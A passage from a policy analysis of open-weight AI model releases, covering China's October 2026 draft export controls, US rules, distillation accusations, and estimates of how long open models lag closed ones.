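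Shared influences like these lower the chance of at least one release below 83 per cent, even if each developer's average chance stays the same. Suppose the political climate is relaxed half the time, when each developer has a 35 per cent chance of publishing, and tense the other half, when each has a 5 per cent chance. The average is still 20 per cent. The chance that at least one of the eight publishes is 97 per cent in the relaxed climate and 34 per cent in the tense one, or about 65 per cent overall. If all eight always made the same decision, it would be 20 per cent.

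But companies facing the same conditions don't always make the same decision. Tencent published Hy4's weights four days after Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max without releasing its weights, though both companies had presumably read the same draft rules.

Developers also copy one another. Baidu followed DeepSeek, and Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8-Max within days of K3's launch. Copying can't affect the chance that somebody goes first, but it increases the number of releases that follow. Each later release matters less because the public already has something similar. If Lee is right about the study group, copying also helps developers build their next models sooner, so the number of companies able to publish may depend on earlier releases.

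Expectations can also affect the first release. A developer that expects a rival to publish within weeks has little reason to hold back, and it gets more attention by going first. If this raises each developer's chance of publishing from 20 to 30 per cent, the chance that at least one of the eight publishes rises from 83 to 94 per cent. If a common rule prevents six of them from publishing, the chance that at least one of the other two does rises from 36 to 51 per cent. If the six visibly kept the rule, the other two might worry less about a rival publishing first. But either could then offer the only strong free model in the world, which might tempt it to publish.

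## Government decisions in Beijing and Washington

Rival companies find it hard to agree on a common rule about publishing weights, and harder to enforce one, but a government can set and enforce a rule for every developer in its jurisdiction. By late 2026, most of the strongest open-weight models came from companies in Beijing, Hangzhou and Shenzhen, which answer to the same national officials. The US government has similar authority over Meta and OpenAI. By early December, neither government had banned its own companies from publishing weights, but both had written rules relevant to the practice.

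### Xi's speech of July 2026

Chinese officials had reason to be pleased with open models. In July 2026, an industry ministry official said that global downloads of Chinese open models had passed 10 billion, according to Global Times' *Global downloads of China's open-source AI models exceed 10 billion* (2026). A few days earlier, on 17 July, Xi had told the World AI Conference that China must "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing".

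Some observers took this line as a promise that the releases would continue, but Webster points out that Xi then told his audience to "strengthen risk awareness, and ensure security and controllability", and closed by asking for better measures against loss of control. Chinese leaders have paired development with security in this way since at least 2014. The phrase about open source goes back to a 2017 national AI plan, whose drafters could not have had downloadable language models in mind.

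Webster has no doubt that the Chinese government could stop companies in China from publishing weights, by law or otherwise. He infers that officials did not see DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. This inference may be slightly hasty, because officials may not have examined the models closely, or agreed on a view, before the weights were published.

He doubts that fear of dissidents would lead to a ban, because the police can already trace people who try to organise online and the best models need expensive hardware. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese targets are a more likely trigger. A joint American and British assessment found that recent Chinese models lagged significantly in offensive cyber ability, which may help explain why the government hadn't acted by August. Mark Witzke of the University of California San Diego expected that to change. He told Shen (2026)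 that as open models became nearly as risky as Anthropic's Mythos, China might decide, as the United States had, that such models were too dangerous to release.

### What the draft would control

On 16 October the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to China's catalogue of technologies prohibited or restricted from export. The announcement, 商务部 (2026), lists 23 of them under AI and the rest under biomedicine and solar power. Companies can't export prohibited technologies and need a licence to export restricted ones, as CGTN (2025) explained when the ministry last revised the catalogue. Jincheng Tongda & Neal, a Chinese law firm, counts six prohibited and 17 restricted technologies among the AI entries.

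The prohibited entries are fairly narrow. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions On The Export Of Advanced* (2026), they include tools that write malicious code to attack critical systems, high-performance agents for settings such as defence, and large models that a company trains on "core data" (the most sensitive category in Chinese data law) and offers as a service.

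The restricted entries matter more for open weights. One of them covers the core technology of large models, including the weights, source code, architecture and key checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training. It applies to any model that meets one of three conditions:

- its training took at least 10^26 operations
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters
- it ranks among the world's top ten on some recognised measure

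The ministry seems to have borrowed the first number from the United States. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, traces it to an executive order that President Biden signed in 2023. No released Chinese model had reached that threshold by 20 October. The largest Chinese training runs had used about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of it, according to estimates by the research group Epoch AI.

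Chinese developers are unlikely to reach 10^26 training operations soon with the designs they favour, which use only a small part of the model for each token. Qwen3.8-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters but uses 95 billion for each token. At six operations per active parameter per token, Alibaba would have to train it on about 175 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, nearly 12 times as many as DeepSeek used for V3.

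Such models meet the second condition more easily. Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's Ernie 5.0 all have more than 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek and Z.ai had nothing that large in October, but ChinaTalk expected their next models to exceed 2 trillion. Alibaba had announced plans in September for models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters. A developer could deliberately keep a model just under 2 trillion.

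The third condition is the vaguest. The draft refers to rankings by mainstream testing organisations and large industrial platforms without naming any. The rankings can cover overall performance, specialised skills, safety, training efficiency or usage. A small, cheap model could therefore qualify through popularity alone, as DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash-1017 might have done on OpenRouter in October. Akin notes that the ranking that matters is the one at the time of export, so a company might escape the rule by waiting for rivals to push its model out of the top ten.

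### How "important data" fits in

A separate category, "important data", has caused some confusion. China's internet regulator defines it broadly as information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. According to Bloomberg's account in The Straits Times, *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), the draft would restrict models that are trained on important data and also have either 2 trillion parameters or a top-ten ranking. On that reading, the draft would not restrict a very large model trained without such data.

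Akin, Jincheng Tongda & Neal and ChinaTalk all treat important data as a separate ground for control, so on their reading a model can be controlled for its size alone. This is probably right, since Jincheng Tongda & Neal reviewed the draft's exceptions and found that those for important data do not exempt a model from the size, computation and ranking conditions.

One exception lets a developer use important data for up to 0.1 per cent of the training material if it takes the necessary security measures, the model does not reproduce the data, and the data did not substantially improve the model's help with core technologies in the field concerned. Another covers important data that anyone can lawfully obtain. If the 0.1 per cent refers to tokens, a developer training on 15 trillion tokens could include 15 billion tokens of important data. It would have to identify those tokens, which may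 be difficult with text collected from the whole internet.

### Registration now, licences later

The licensing rules were only a proposal, but a registration requirement took effect the day it was announced. Until the final catalogue comes into force, anyone exporting a listed technology has to register the export with the ministry first, even if the export had already begun. Registration applies when a company transfers ownership of the technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under foreign ownership or control, and in any other case the ministry specifies. Companies judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list.

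ChinaTalk found no earlier case in which a revision of the catalogue came with interim registration. The registration form also covers exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-source releases. If so, the ministry would learn about a release before it happened.

The ministry was much more accommodating about open source in its answers to journalists, which Xinhua published that evening. It said the catalogue would not cover technology already in the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. A company that wants to open-source a restricted AI technology could use automatic licensing, which the ministry described as approval more or less on filing. Automatic licensing would also apply to a Chinese company's own data centres abroad and to joint research that uses foreign resources. Foreign customers could keep using restricted models through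 an API, an app or a website without an export licence.

A Chinese developer would need an ordinary licence to install a restricted model in one German hospital, but would get an automatic one to release the model to the whole world. This arrangement makes more sense if the ministry is worried about companies selling China's best technology to foreign buyers, since it would do little to keep a dangerous model from foreigners.

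### A model the size of Kimi K3

Suppose Moonshot has finished but not yet published a new model with 2.8 trillion parameters, the same number as Kimi K3. Unless Bloomberg's reading is correct, exceeding the 2-trillion-parameter limit is enough to make the model at least restricted, whatever its training data. This holds even though Moonshot would probably have used far fewer than 10^26 operations. If the company had trained it on core data, the model would be prohibited and therefore ineligible for automatic licensing, which is only for restricted technologies.

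What Moonshot has to do next depends on how it supplies the model.

| How foreigners get the model | Treatment once the draft is final |
|---|---|
| API, app or website | Outside the controls |
| Moonshot's own servers abroad | An export, with automatic licensing available |
| Installation on a foreign customer's servers | An export that needs a licence |
| A light version on a phone or laptop | Outside the controls |
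| Weights published for download | Automatic licensing, then exempt as public technology |

The last row is open to dispute. In 2025 the ministry defined a technology export as a transfer out of China through trade, investment, or economic and technological cooperation, according to Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies*. A free download has no buyer and no contract, so a lawyer could argue that it isn't an export. But the ministry offers licences for open-sourcing, so it presumably thinks that companies need them.

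It's also unclear what counts as open source. K3's licence requires larger hosting companies to sign an agreement with Moonshot, which the usual definition would not allow. If the ministry applies that definition strictly, the licence might not qualify for automatic treatment, although the official who approves the filing may not care about the distinction.

The new requirements may affect cloud companies first. Moonshot published K3's weights 11 days after launching the model. An American host that wants to offer such a model on the day its weights are published may need a copy earlier, and an early copy is not in the public domain. According to *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026), Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute thought the requirements could delay or prevent partnerships with global cloud providers, and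 that nobody yet knew what immediate clearance would mean in practice.

The draft does not affect K3 itself, because Moonshot published it in July. *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026) tests several existing models against the draft and finds that the open version of Qwen3.8-Max is also exempt, as is DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters but ranks in the top ten. Ernie 5.0 is not exempt, because Baidu never published it. A foreign bank could download K3 freely, but Baidu would need a licence to install Ernie on the bank's computers. The exemption for Qwen3.8-Max may not cover the fuller version that Alibaba sells only through its API.

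ChinaTalk noted that this gives companies a reason to publish large models before the catalogue becomes final. The rule, meant to slow the spread of Chinese technology, could therefore speed some of it up for a few months.

### After the consultation closed

The public could comment until 15 November. The ministry does not appear to have issued a final catalogue in the following three weeks. Akin wrote on 20 November that the scope of the controls was still unsettled, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), dated 3 December, still describes the controls as proposed.

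This delay is normal. Global Times reported the previous draft revision in January 2025, and the ministry finalized it on 15 July. At the same pace, the AI entries would become final around the end of April 2027. The registration requirement stays in force until then.

The ministry can move faster. On 30 November it announced that companies would need licences to export certain robots, components and robot software from 29 December, according to UA.News' *China to restrict exports of robots and components from December 29* (2026). Those rules cover dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, and do not depend on the technology catalogue. China's economic planning agency said in early November that it was speeding up safety standards and ethical guidelines for AI developers, Ding and Anderson reported.

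Open releases continued in the meantime. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro 19 days after registration became compulsory, and Tencent published Hy4 on 20 November. By the end of the month even state-owned China Telecom had an open-weight model on Hugging Face, though at 285 billion parameters it was far below the draft's size limit. Nobody has reported that officials delayed any of these releases, and Moonshot and Tencent don't appear to have said whether they registered their models. Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max closed, but the draft does not seem to have required it to.

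### What Beijing wants

The government describes the revision as routine. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) quotes Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, who compared the catalogue with export controls in the United States, the European Union and Japan. The ministry has revised the catalogue several times since 2001, but interim registration and most of the AI entries were new. Ryan Etzcorn of the consultancy Ankura China Advisors told Bloomberg that the revision was "more than routine maintenance".

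*陸收緊AI大模型技術出口 反擊美國封鎖人工智慧晶片*, published by Taiwan's 聯合新聞網, presented the draft as retaliation for American limits on chip exports. The timing fits, since the two countries had been adding restrictions for years. But the draft would be very mild retaliation, because American companies could still call Chinese models through an API and download any that Chinese developers published, which covers most of their current use of those models.

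ChinaTalk and 荣 both emphasise ownership, which explains more of the text. Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, moved from China to Singapore in 2025 and then agreed to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion. Chinese authorities blocked the sale in April 2026 under their rules on foreign investment, and Manus announced in August that the deal was off. The new registration rule covers this kind of change of control. There was a precedent in 2020, when Beijing added algorithms to the catalogue after the first Trump administration told TikTok's owner to sell its American business or face a ban.

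Charles Li of the security company TeamT5 gave Ding and Anderson another explanation: Beijing increasingly regards its models' cyber abilities as strategic assets. This fits the entries on malicious code and on finding software flaws, but fits less well with automatic licences for publishing very large general-purpose models, which may also have such abilities.

In *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), a Bloomberg column printed in The Straits Times, Catherine Thorbecke argues that Beijing is not shutting off the supply now but is making clear that it can. That seems the best short description of the draft's effect on open weights, whatever its drafters intended. If officials had wanted to stop open releases in October, they would not have offered companies approval on filing. But once every large release needs a licence, officials could refuse some releases without a new law,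 and they would know which companies to contact.

### Washington's rules

In January 2025, in the last days of Biden's presidency, the US Commerce Department issued a regulation known as the AI diffusion rule. Besides limiting chip exports, it would have required licences to send the weights of the most powerful closed models to many countries. It set the threshold at 10^26 operations, a figure China later adopted, and exempted published weights. Officials reasoned that open models were still weaker than the best closed ones and that, for the time being, their benefits outweighed their risks. Both governments therefore wrote stricter rules for closed weights than for published ones.

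The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), it did not formally remove the text until 16 November 2026, in a new chip regulation where it noted that the old rule had never been enforced. The withdrawal did not directly affect open models, because they had been exempt from the start.

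The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 went further and encouraged open models. It argued that American open models could become global standards, and it proposed helping start-ups and academics get computing power. It also said that the choice between an open and a closed release was up to the developer. The plan asked government evaluators to test Chinese models, including for censorship and Communist Party talking points. Such tests can warn Americans about a model, but they don't let the US government decide whether a Chinese company releases it.

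The US government was more willing to intervene with closed models. Shivam reports that on 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to stop foreigners from using two models, including Fable 5. The department had withdrawn the order by 6 July, according to a trade bulletin from Shenzhen's city government. Anthropic could cut off access and later restore it because the models ran on servers it controlled. If the weights had already been on Hugging Face, the order could not have stopped foreigners who had downloaded them from using the models.

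### The dispute over Chinese models in America

In the summer of 2026, American officials accused Moonshot of distilling leading US models to build K3, and said they might investigate Chinese companies and impose sanctions. The Chinese government rejected the charge and argued that developers in both countries use distillation widely, according to the summary in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question about the United States*. On 8 September three US security agencies repeated the accusation in a joint advisory and recommended defences to American companies, according to Sinocism's *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory on Chinese AI* (2026).

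American companies that build on Chinese models had a good deal to lose. China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) said in its July statement that nearly 200 US start-ups had appealed to Washington not to cut off their access to Chinese open models. The appeal suited the ministry, which may have described it in the way that best served its own position. But start-ups had an understandable reason to sign, since they may have built their products on a free model and a comparable closed one could cost them much more to run.

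Larger companies supported open models in general. Nvidia, which sells chips for running such models, launched an alliance with Microsoft, IBM and others the same month, arguing that security teams need AI they can inspect and run themselves.

Some members of Congress have wanted to go much further than the White House. Josh Hawley, one of the two senators who wrote to Zuckerberg about LLaMA in 2023, introduced a bill in January 2025 that would ban imports of AI technology developed in China. Read literally, the ban could apply to a student who downloads a DeepSeek model. The No Adversarial AI Act, which members of both parties introduced that June, is narrower and would keep AI from China and other adversaries out of federal agencies.

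The administration has put more effort into competing. On 16 November the Commerce Department named 33 groups of companies that will offer foreign buyers complete American packages of chips, models and applications, with government help on financing and export licences, according to IT之家's *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海*. A foreign ministry that buys such a package has less reason to download Qwen, but a developer with no budget will probably still prefer Qwen because it is free.

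### What either government could stop

Beijing could stop the next Kimi or DeepSeek flagship from being released with open weights, probably within days. It would have to deal with perhaps ten companies, whose founders, staff and offices are mostly in China, and the Manus case suggests that moving to Singapore would not put a company beyond Beijing's reach. Moonshot and Tencent announced their last flagships one to two weeks before publishing the weights, which gave officials time to object. An employee could still leak the weights despite a ban, but each leak would be a crime, and the developer's regular releases would end.

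The ban would probably drive away many of the foreign users that Chinese companies have won with open weights. Beijing would also have no control over K3, V4 Pro or the thousands of models that people have built from Qwen. Models already in circulation would slowly become outdated but would keep any dangerous abilities they have.

Washington could probably stop Meta and OpenAI from publishing large models too, at least until a court had considered whether weights count as speech. It has far less power over Chinese models. It can keep them off government computers, as it did with DeepSeek's products in October. It could also forbid American cloud companies to host them, which would limit access to a model as large as K3, because few people can run it themselves. Sanctions on Moonshot would have a similar effect, since large hosts need an agreement with the company. But Americans could still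 download a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model from a foreign website or a torrent and run it on a good laptop, and enforcing a ban would mean policing what people download.

Chips give Washington more influence over what Chinese developers can publish. The November regulation requires exporters to get a licence before supplying chips to any data centre in the world that will give Chinese companies more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100s. If H100s performed like the chips DeepSeek used, training its V3 model on 750 of them would take about five months, and the largest Chinese training runs, at about 2 × 10^25 operations, would take more than two and a half years.

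Chinese companies have other chips, however. unwire.hk's *中國電信用華為晶片預訓練 Xing4.1-Preview 動用 8,192 顆* (2026) reported that China Telecom pretrained its new open model on 8,192 of Huawei's Ascend 910C processors. This suggests that American chip controls will delay Chinese developers more than stop them, though the model uses only 17 billion parameters per token, so it doesn't prove that Huawei's chips could produce the next K3.

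Each government has the most control over its own companies' future models, but each has a reason not to restrict them as long as the other doesn't restrict its own. Foreign developers could switch to Muse Spark Open if Beijing stopped open releases by Chinese companies, or to Kimi if Washington stopped Meta's. The Chinese ministry said in October that it was ready to work with other countries on the spread of AI technology and the risk of losing control of it, but its proposals did not include a common limit on publishing weights.

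## How far the models would have spread without open release

A government that stopped its own companies from publishing weights would delay the spread of a model only until a developer elsewhere published an equally good one. Developers have withheld strong models before, and researchers have measured how long open models take to catch up with closed ones, which allows a rough estimate of the delay.

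### GPT-2 and GPT-3

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, in February 2019. At first it published only a much smaller version, because it feared people would use the full model to mass-produce deceptive text. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had built his own version by June and planned to release it, but changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others. In August two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a model of the same size that they had trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November. Without the two graduates, the public would have waited about nine months for a comparable model instead of about six.

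GPT-3 took much longer. OpenAI described the 175-billion-parameter model in May 2020 and kept the weights private. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier's 2022 set of case studies for Rethink Priorities, traces what happened next. Google's sister company DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, within seven months, but did not publish its weights. Meta's OPT-175B arrived in May 2022, 23 months after GPT-3, and was about 2 per cent less accurate on average across 14 tests. Even then, researchers had to apply for the weights.

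In November 2022 Cottier was 90 per cent confident that nobody could simply download a model clearly better than GPT-3. Such a model became downloadable when LLaMA leaked in March 2023, nearly three years after OpenAI's GPT-3 paper.

Cost explains much of the difference between the two cases. Cottier estimated that GPT-3's final training run cost about $12 million, roughly 240 times what the Brown graduates had used. He concluded that the main obstacle to building such a model was getting enough computing power, followed by finding people who knew how to train one.

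But several developers overcame both obstacles before OPT came out in May 2022 and still didn't release their models to the public. Cottier identified nine GPT-3-like models from that period, none with widely accessible weights. Until then, according to *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, developers usually got the weights of such a model through "incremental research", building their own variation on earlier work. After OPT, more people obtained published weights than trained a model themselves.

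### What the published papers were worth

OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights private but published how it had built the model. Cottier thought this mattered most to companies that were already strong, such as Google and DeepMind, which had the engineers, data and computers for a similar model and mainly did not know how useful it would be. He estimated that without the GPT-3 paper, and an earlier one on how performance improves with scale, another developer would have taken about six months to build an equally capable model or discover the scaling pattern behind it. His 90 per cent interval was one to 18 months.

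The technical details saved less time. Cottier estimated that knowing all of GPT-3's training settings would save a replicator about 8 per cent of the computing cost. The research collective EleutherAI saved about a month on GPT-NeoX-20B by copying those settings. It lost about two months because nobody had published suitable training code, while Meta lost only about two weeks for the same reason. Secrecy about methods seems to slow a small group much more than a large company.

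Cottier acknowledged that these are one researcher's rough estimates from a small number of cases. They still suggest that the wait for OPT would have been longer than 23 months if OpenAI had also kept its methods secret. The same reasoning applies to Chinese developers, who have published detailed reports along with their weights. If DeepSeek had kept V3 private, its competitors would have had neither the model nor the report on how it was built.

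### How far behind open models were in 2026

Open models have recently caught up much faster than OPT did. Epoch AI found that between January and late May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. It compared them on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

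For each day in that period, Epoch took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch treated an open model as one that might have caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of simulated recalculations. If Epoch had required a higher central estimate instead, the average lag would have been six months. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out on 20 April. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score on 18 November, so the lag on the stricter test was at least five months.

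Epoch gave two reasons why its estimate of the gap may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers work harder to raise scores on public ones. Closed developers also don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public tests understated the gap by almost a factor of two. It also warned that tests may overstate the gap, because testers often run open models through outside hosts, which may not serve them at full quality.

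Lags vary by skill, too. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly on which open models were about seven months behind. The lag for hacking matters more, because defenders can use it to prepare. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

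The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks against a company network, the model got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI considered the second result weaker evidence because it had fewer simulations. It also warned that the findings didn't predict how soon open models would match the large jumps that closed models had made in April.

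Tests of Kimi K3 gave some reason for that caution. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested the model before Moonshot published its weights and reported the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, K3 averaged 32 per cent on a test of exploiting browser flaws, compared with 76 per cent for the leading American models. The American models gained full control of the target in 20 of 41 tasks, while K3 never did. But K3 completed the simulated network attack once in ten attempts. A later Epoch analysis, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on an index of cyber skills.

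Estimates still differed at the end of the year. On 3 December, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested that the lag for Chinese models could grow to nine months as the United States made it harder to rent advanced chips abroad and American companies blocked distillation.

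The lag was longer for earlier models. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, which uses a set of unusual machine-learning problems, found that an open model took more than a year to match GPT-4. DeepSeek's R1 came four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model, though it didn't completely catch up.

### Who can build and who publishes

The four-month lag is short only because some of the developers that catch up publish their weights, so it does not prove that capabilities would spread whatever developers decide.

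By the time Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 as an open model on 27 January 2026, at least four other companies had built models of roughly the same quality without publishing the weights. Epoch scored Kimi K2.5 at 148.2. OpenAI's o3 had scored 147.3 in April 2025, more than nine months earlier. xAI passed o3's score with Grok 4 in July, and Google and Anthropic passed it in November. Some of these differences are within the margin of error, so the exact order is uncertain.

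By late May 2026 at least nine developers had reached 146 points: five American companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta) and four Chinese ones (Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek). Only the Chinese companies had published the weights of a model that strong. The American companies had at least as much money and better access to chips, so lack of ability doesn't explain why they kept their models closed. One company's restraint may change little when several others could publish, but a developer that can build such a model won't necessarily release its weights.

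The supply that people use may be even more concentrated. In the Hugging Face count from mid-2025, Qwen was the base for 77 per cent of the models derived from Qwen, Llama or DeepSeek. If Alibaba and the Chinese industry ministry used the same counting method in 2026, Alibaba accounted for nearly a third of all downloads of Chinese open models. Download counts include automated and repeated downloads, so they show roughly which suppliers matter but not how many people would be worse off without them.

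The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* describes Chinese laboratories as the global default for open weights and American releases as "voluntary and one-off". It proposes that American companies publish capable models on a regular schedule, after independent safety tests, in return for legal permission to cooperate against theft and distillation. The think tank wants more open releases, so it has an interest in stressing how unreliable the American supply is. But its proposal depends on the companies having some control over that supply.

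### Distillation

The Chinese developers may not have caught up entirely on their own. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It said that Chinese laboratories' apparently rapid progress depended "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models.

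The alleged scale had grown by October, when Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) reported that Anthropic now named seven Chinese companies. Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba and 23 million to Moonshot between May and July. Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026) reported that OpenAI had made a similar accusation against Moonshot.

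Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. China's commerce ministry argued that Chinese models had followed American ones too quickly for distillation to explain them, according to CSET's translation of the ministry's July statement. That argument is not very strong, because Anthropic says MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

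Chinese researchers have described some distillation openly. Mediafax's *China își antrenează modelele AI cu răspunsurile ChatGPT* summarises a Reuters investigation of more than 300 papers, patents and other documents, which found that the practice had spread from universities to industry. Reuters cited a Shanghai team that turned about 5,000 answers from an OpenAI model into training examples for an Alibaba model. People in China's AI industry told Reuters that better algorithms and model designs had also contributed to its progress.

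Some distillation clearly happened, but nobody outside the companies knows how much time it saved. Anthropic competes with the developers it accuses and supports export controls on chips, and the published figures give the number of exchanges but don't show how they affected the finished models. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) makes a similar point about the U.S. government's advisory.

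If each exchange contained 2,000 tokens, an invented figure, the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's first report would come to 32 billion tokens. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion, more than 400 times as many. But a small amount of good material can matter a great deal late in training, as Stanford's Alpaca showed with 52,000 examples, so the number of tokens alone doesn't settle how much the exchanges helped.

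K3's weakness at hacking may be a sign of distillation. Anthropic's filters block requests for advanced attacks, so anyone distilling Claude would collect few good examples of them. The Decoder suggests that this may be why K3 did well on general tests and badly on exploits. Moonshot might also have put less effort into hacking, or the American models might have pulled ahead that spring. If distillation accounts for most Chinese progress, it is also hard to explain why GLM-5.2 was only four to seven months behind on AISI's cyber tests, about the same as the general lag.

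A better test of whether distillation mattered may be under way. Anthropic said early evidence showed that new defences had cut the data distillers collected by 90 to 99 per cent. If the other American companies achieve similar cuts and Chinese models fall further behind, distillation probably mattered. Access to chips tightened at about the same time, however, so it will be hard to tell which change caused a wider gap. IBTimes UK also cited unverified reports that Chinese developers had turned to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra when Claude became harder to copy.

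### Theft

Zuckerberg argued that foreign spies could steal closed weights anyway, and he may be right about the best-equipped governments. In a 2024 report, RAND, an American research institute, defined five levels of security for model weights and expected that protection against the most capable states would take years of further investment. Companies can reach the lower levels much sooner, and these would stop many criminals and careless insiders.

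A government that stole a flagship model would probably keep it secret, but criminals might sell copies or post them online. Cottier left theft and leaks out of his study because they didn't seem to have affected the spread of GPT-3-like models. We therefore have little evidence for how often theft would make a flagship model downloadable, and the figures below leave theft out.

### Waiting for training to get cheaper

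If large developers kept their models closed and secure, a smaller one could wait until it could afford to train a similar model. Suppose the original training run cost $100 million and the smaller developer has $1 million. If the cost falls by two-thirds each year, it will be about $1.2 million after four years and will reach $1 million after about 4.2 years.

If an actor has 1/*k* of the original budget and costs fall by a factor of *r* each year, the actor must wait ln *k* / ln *r* years.

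| Yearly fall in cost | Wait with one tenth of the budget | Wait with one hundredth |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| Sixfold | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| Sixteenfold | 0.8 years | 1.7 years |

The threefold rate has the best support. Cottier estimated for Rethink Priorities that the final training run cost $12 million for GPT-3 and $1.7 million for OPT-175B two years later, a fall by a factor of about 2.7 a year. With failed runs and preliminary experiments included, the cost fell from $49 million to $6 million, a factor of about 2.9 a year. Epoch's figures show a similar rate for a later period. DeepSeek's V3, which came about 21 months after GPT-4, scored higher with less than a sixth of the computation, a fall by a factor of 2.8 a year.

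The sixfold annual rate is more speculative. Cottier also found that the better balance between model size and training data that DeepMind described in 2022 would make a GPT-3 equivalent about three times cheaper to train. Combining that full saving with the fall in cost from GPT-3 to OPT gives a drop of about 21-fold in two years, or 4.6-fold a year, a little slower than the sixfold rate. The sixteenfold rate is an assumption, included to show how long a small developer would still have to wait if progress were much faster.

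The calculation leaves out several things that would lengthen the wait. Experiments and failures brought the total cost of GPT-3 to about four times that of the training run. The small developer also needs skilled people and access to chips. Cottier estimated that replicating GPT-3 in 2022 with only about $2 million for computing would have taken talent and hardware that only the top three to seven laboratories had. With $10 million, four people with suitable experience might have managed it. Costs might also fall more slowly if large developers stopped publishing their methods.

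Other omissions make the wait look too long. The small developer could get a bigger budget or distil a closed model. Some developers are also much more efficient than others. Epoch estimates that Kimi K2.5 took about one eighty-sixth of the computation that xAI used for Grok 4, yet less than seven months later it scored slightly higher. Epoch labels its figure for Grok 4 speculative, and the two estimates may not cover the same stages of training. Even so, a skilled company with far less computing power evidently doesn't always have to wait years.

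### What large developers would have had

A large developer can usually match a rival's model within a year, whether or not the rival publishes its weights. DeepMind took seven months to produce a better model than GPT-3. xAI passed o3's score in about three months, and Google and Anthropic did so in about seven. These companies read their rivals' papers and could try their products, but they didn't need the weights.

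Chinese developers would probably have lost more, because they have less access to advanced chips and learn from one another's releases. Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, reported that Z.ai had delayed new models because it could no longer rent as many advanced processors. If Chinese companies had also kept their weights and methods from one another, the weaker ones might have fallen a year or more behind the American frontier. This is a guess, since all of these companies have developed while DeepSeek and Alibaba were publishing.

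Open release probably helped companies and governments able to spend hundreds of millions of dollars get capabilities months sooner. People who call diffusion inevitable are mostly right about this group.

### What the public would have had

For everyone else, the delay depends on how many developers hold back.

If one company had kept its model closed, the public would usually have waited only weeks for a comparable open one. Moonshot published Kimi K2.5, which scored 148.2, in January 2026. Z.ai's GLM-5 came out 15 days later and scored 146.6, a difference within the margin of error. GLM-5.1 came out 70 days after K2.5 and scored 149.9. Without K2.5, the delay would therefore have been between two and ten weeks, or a little more if Z.ai had learned something from K2.5.

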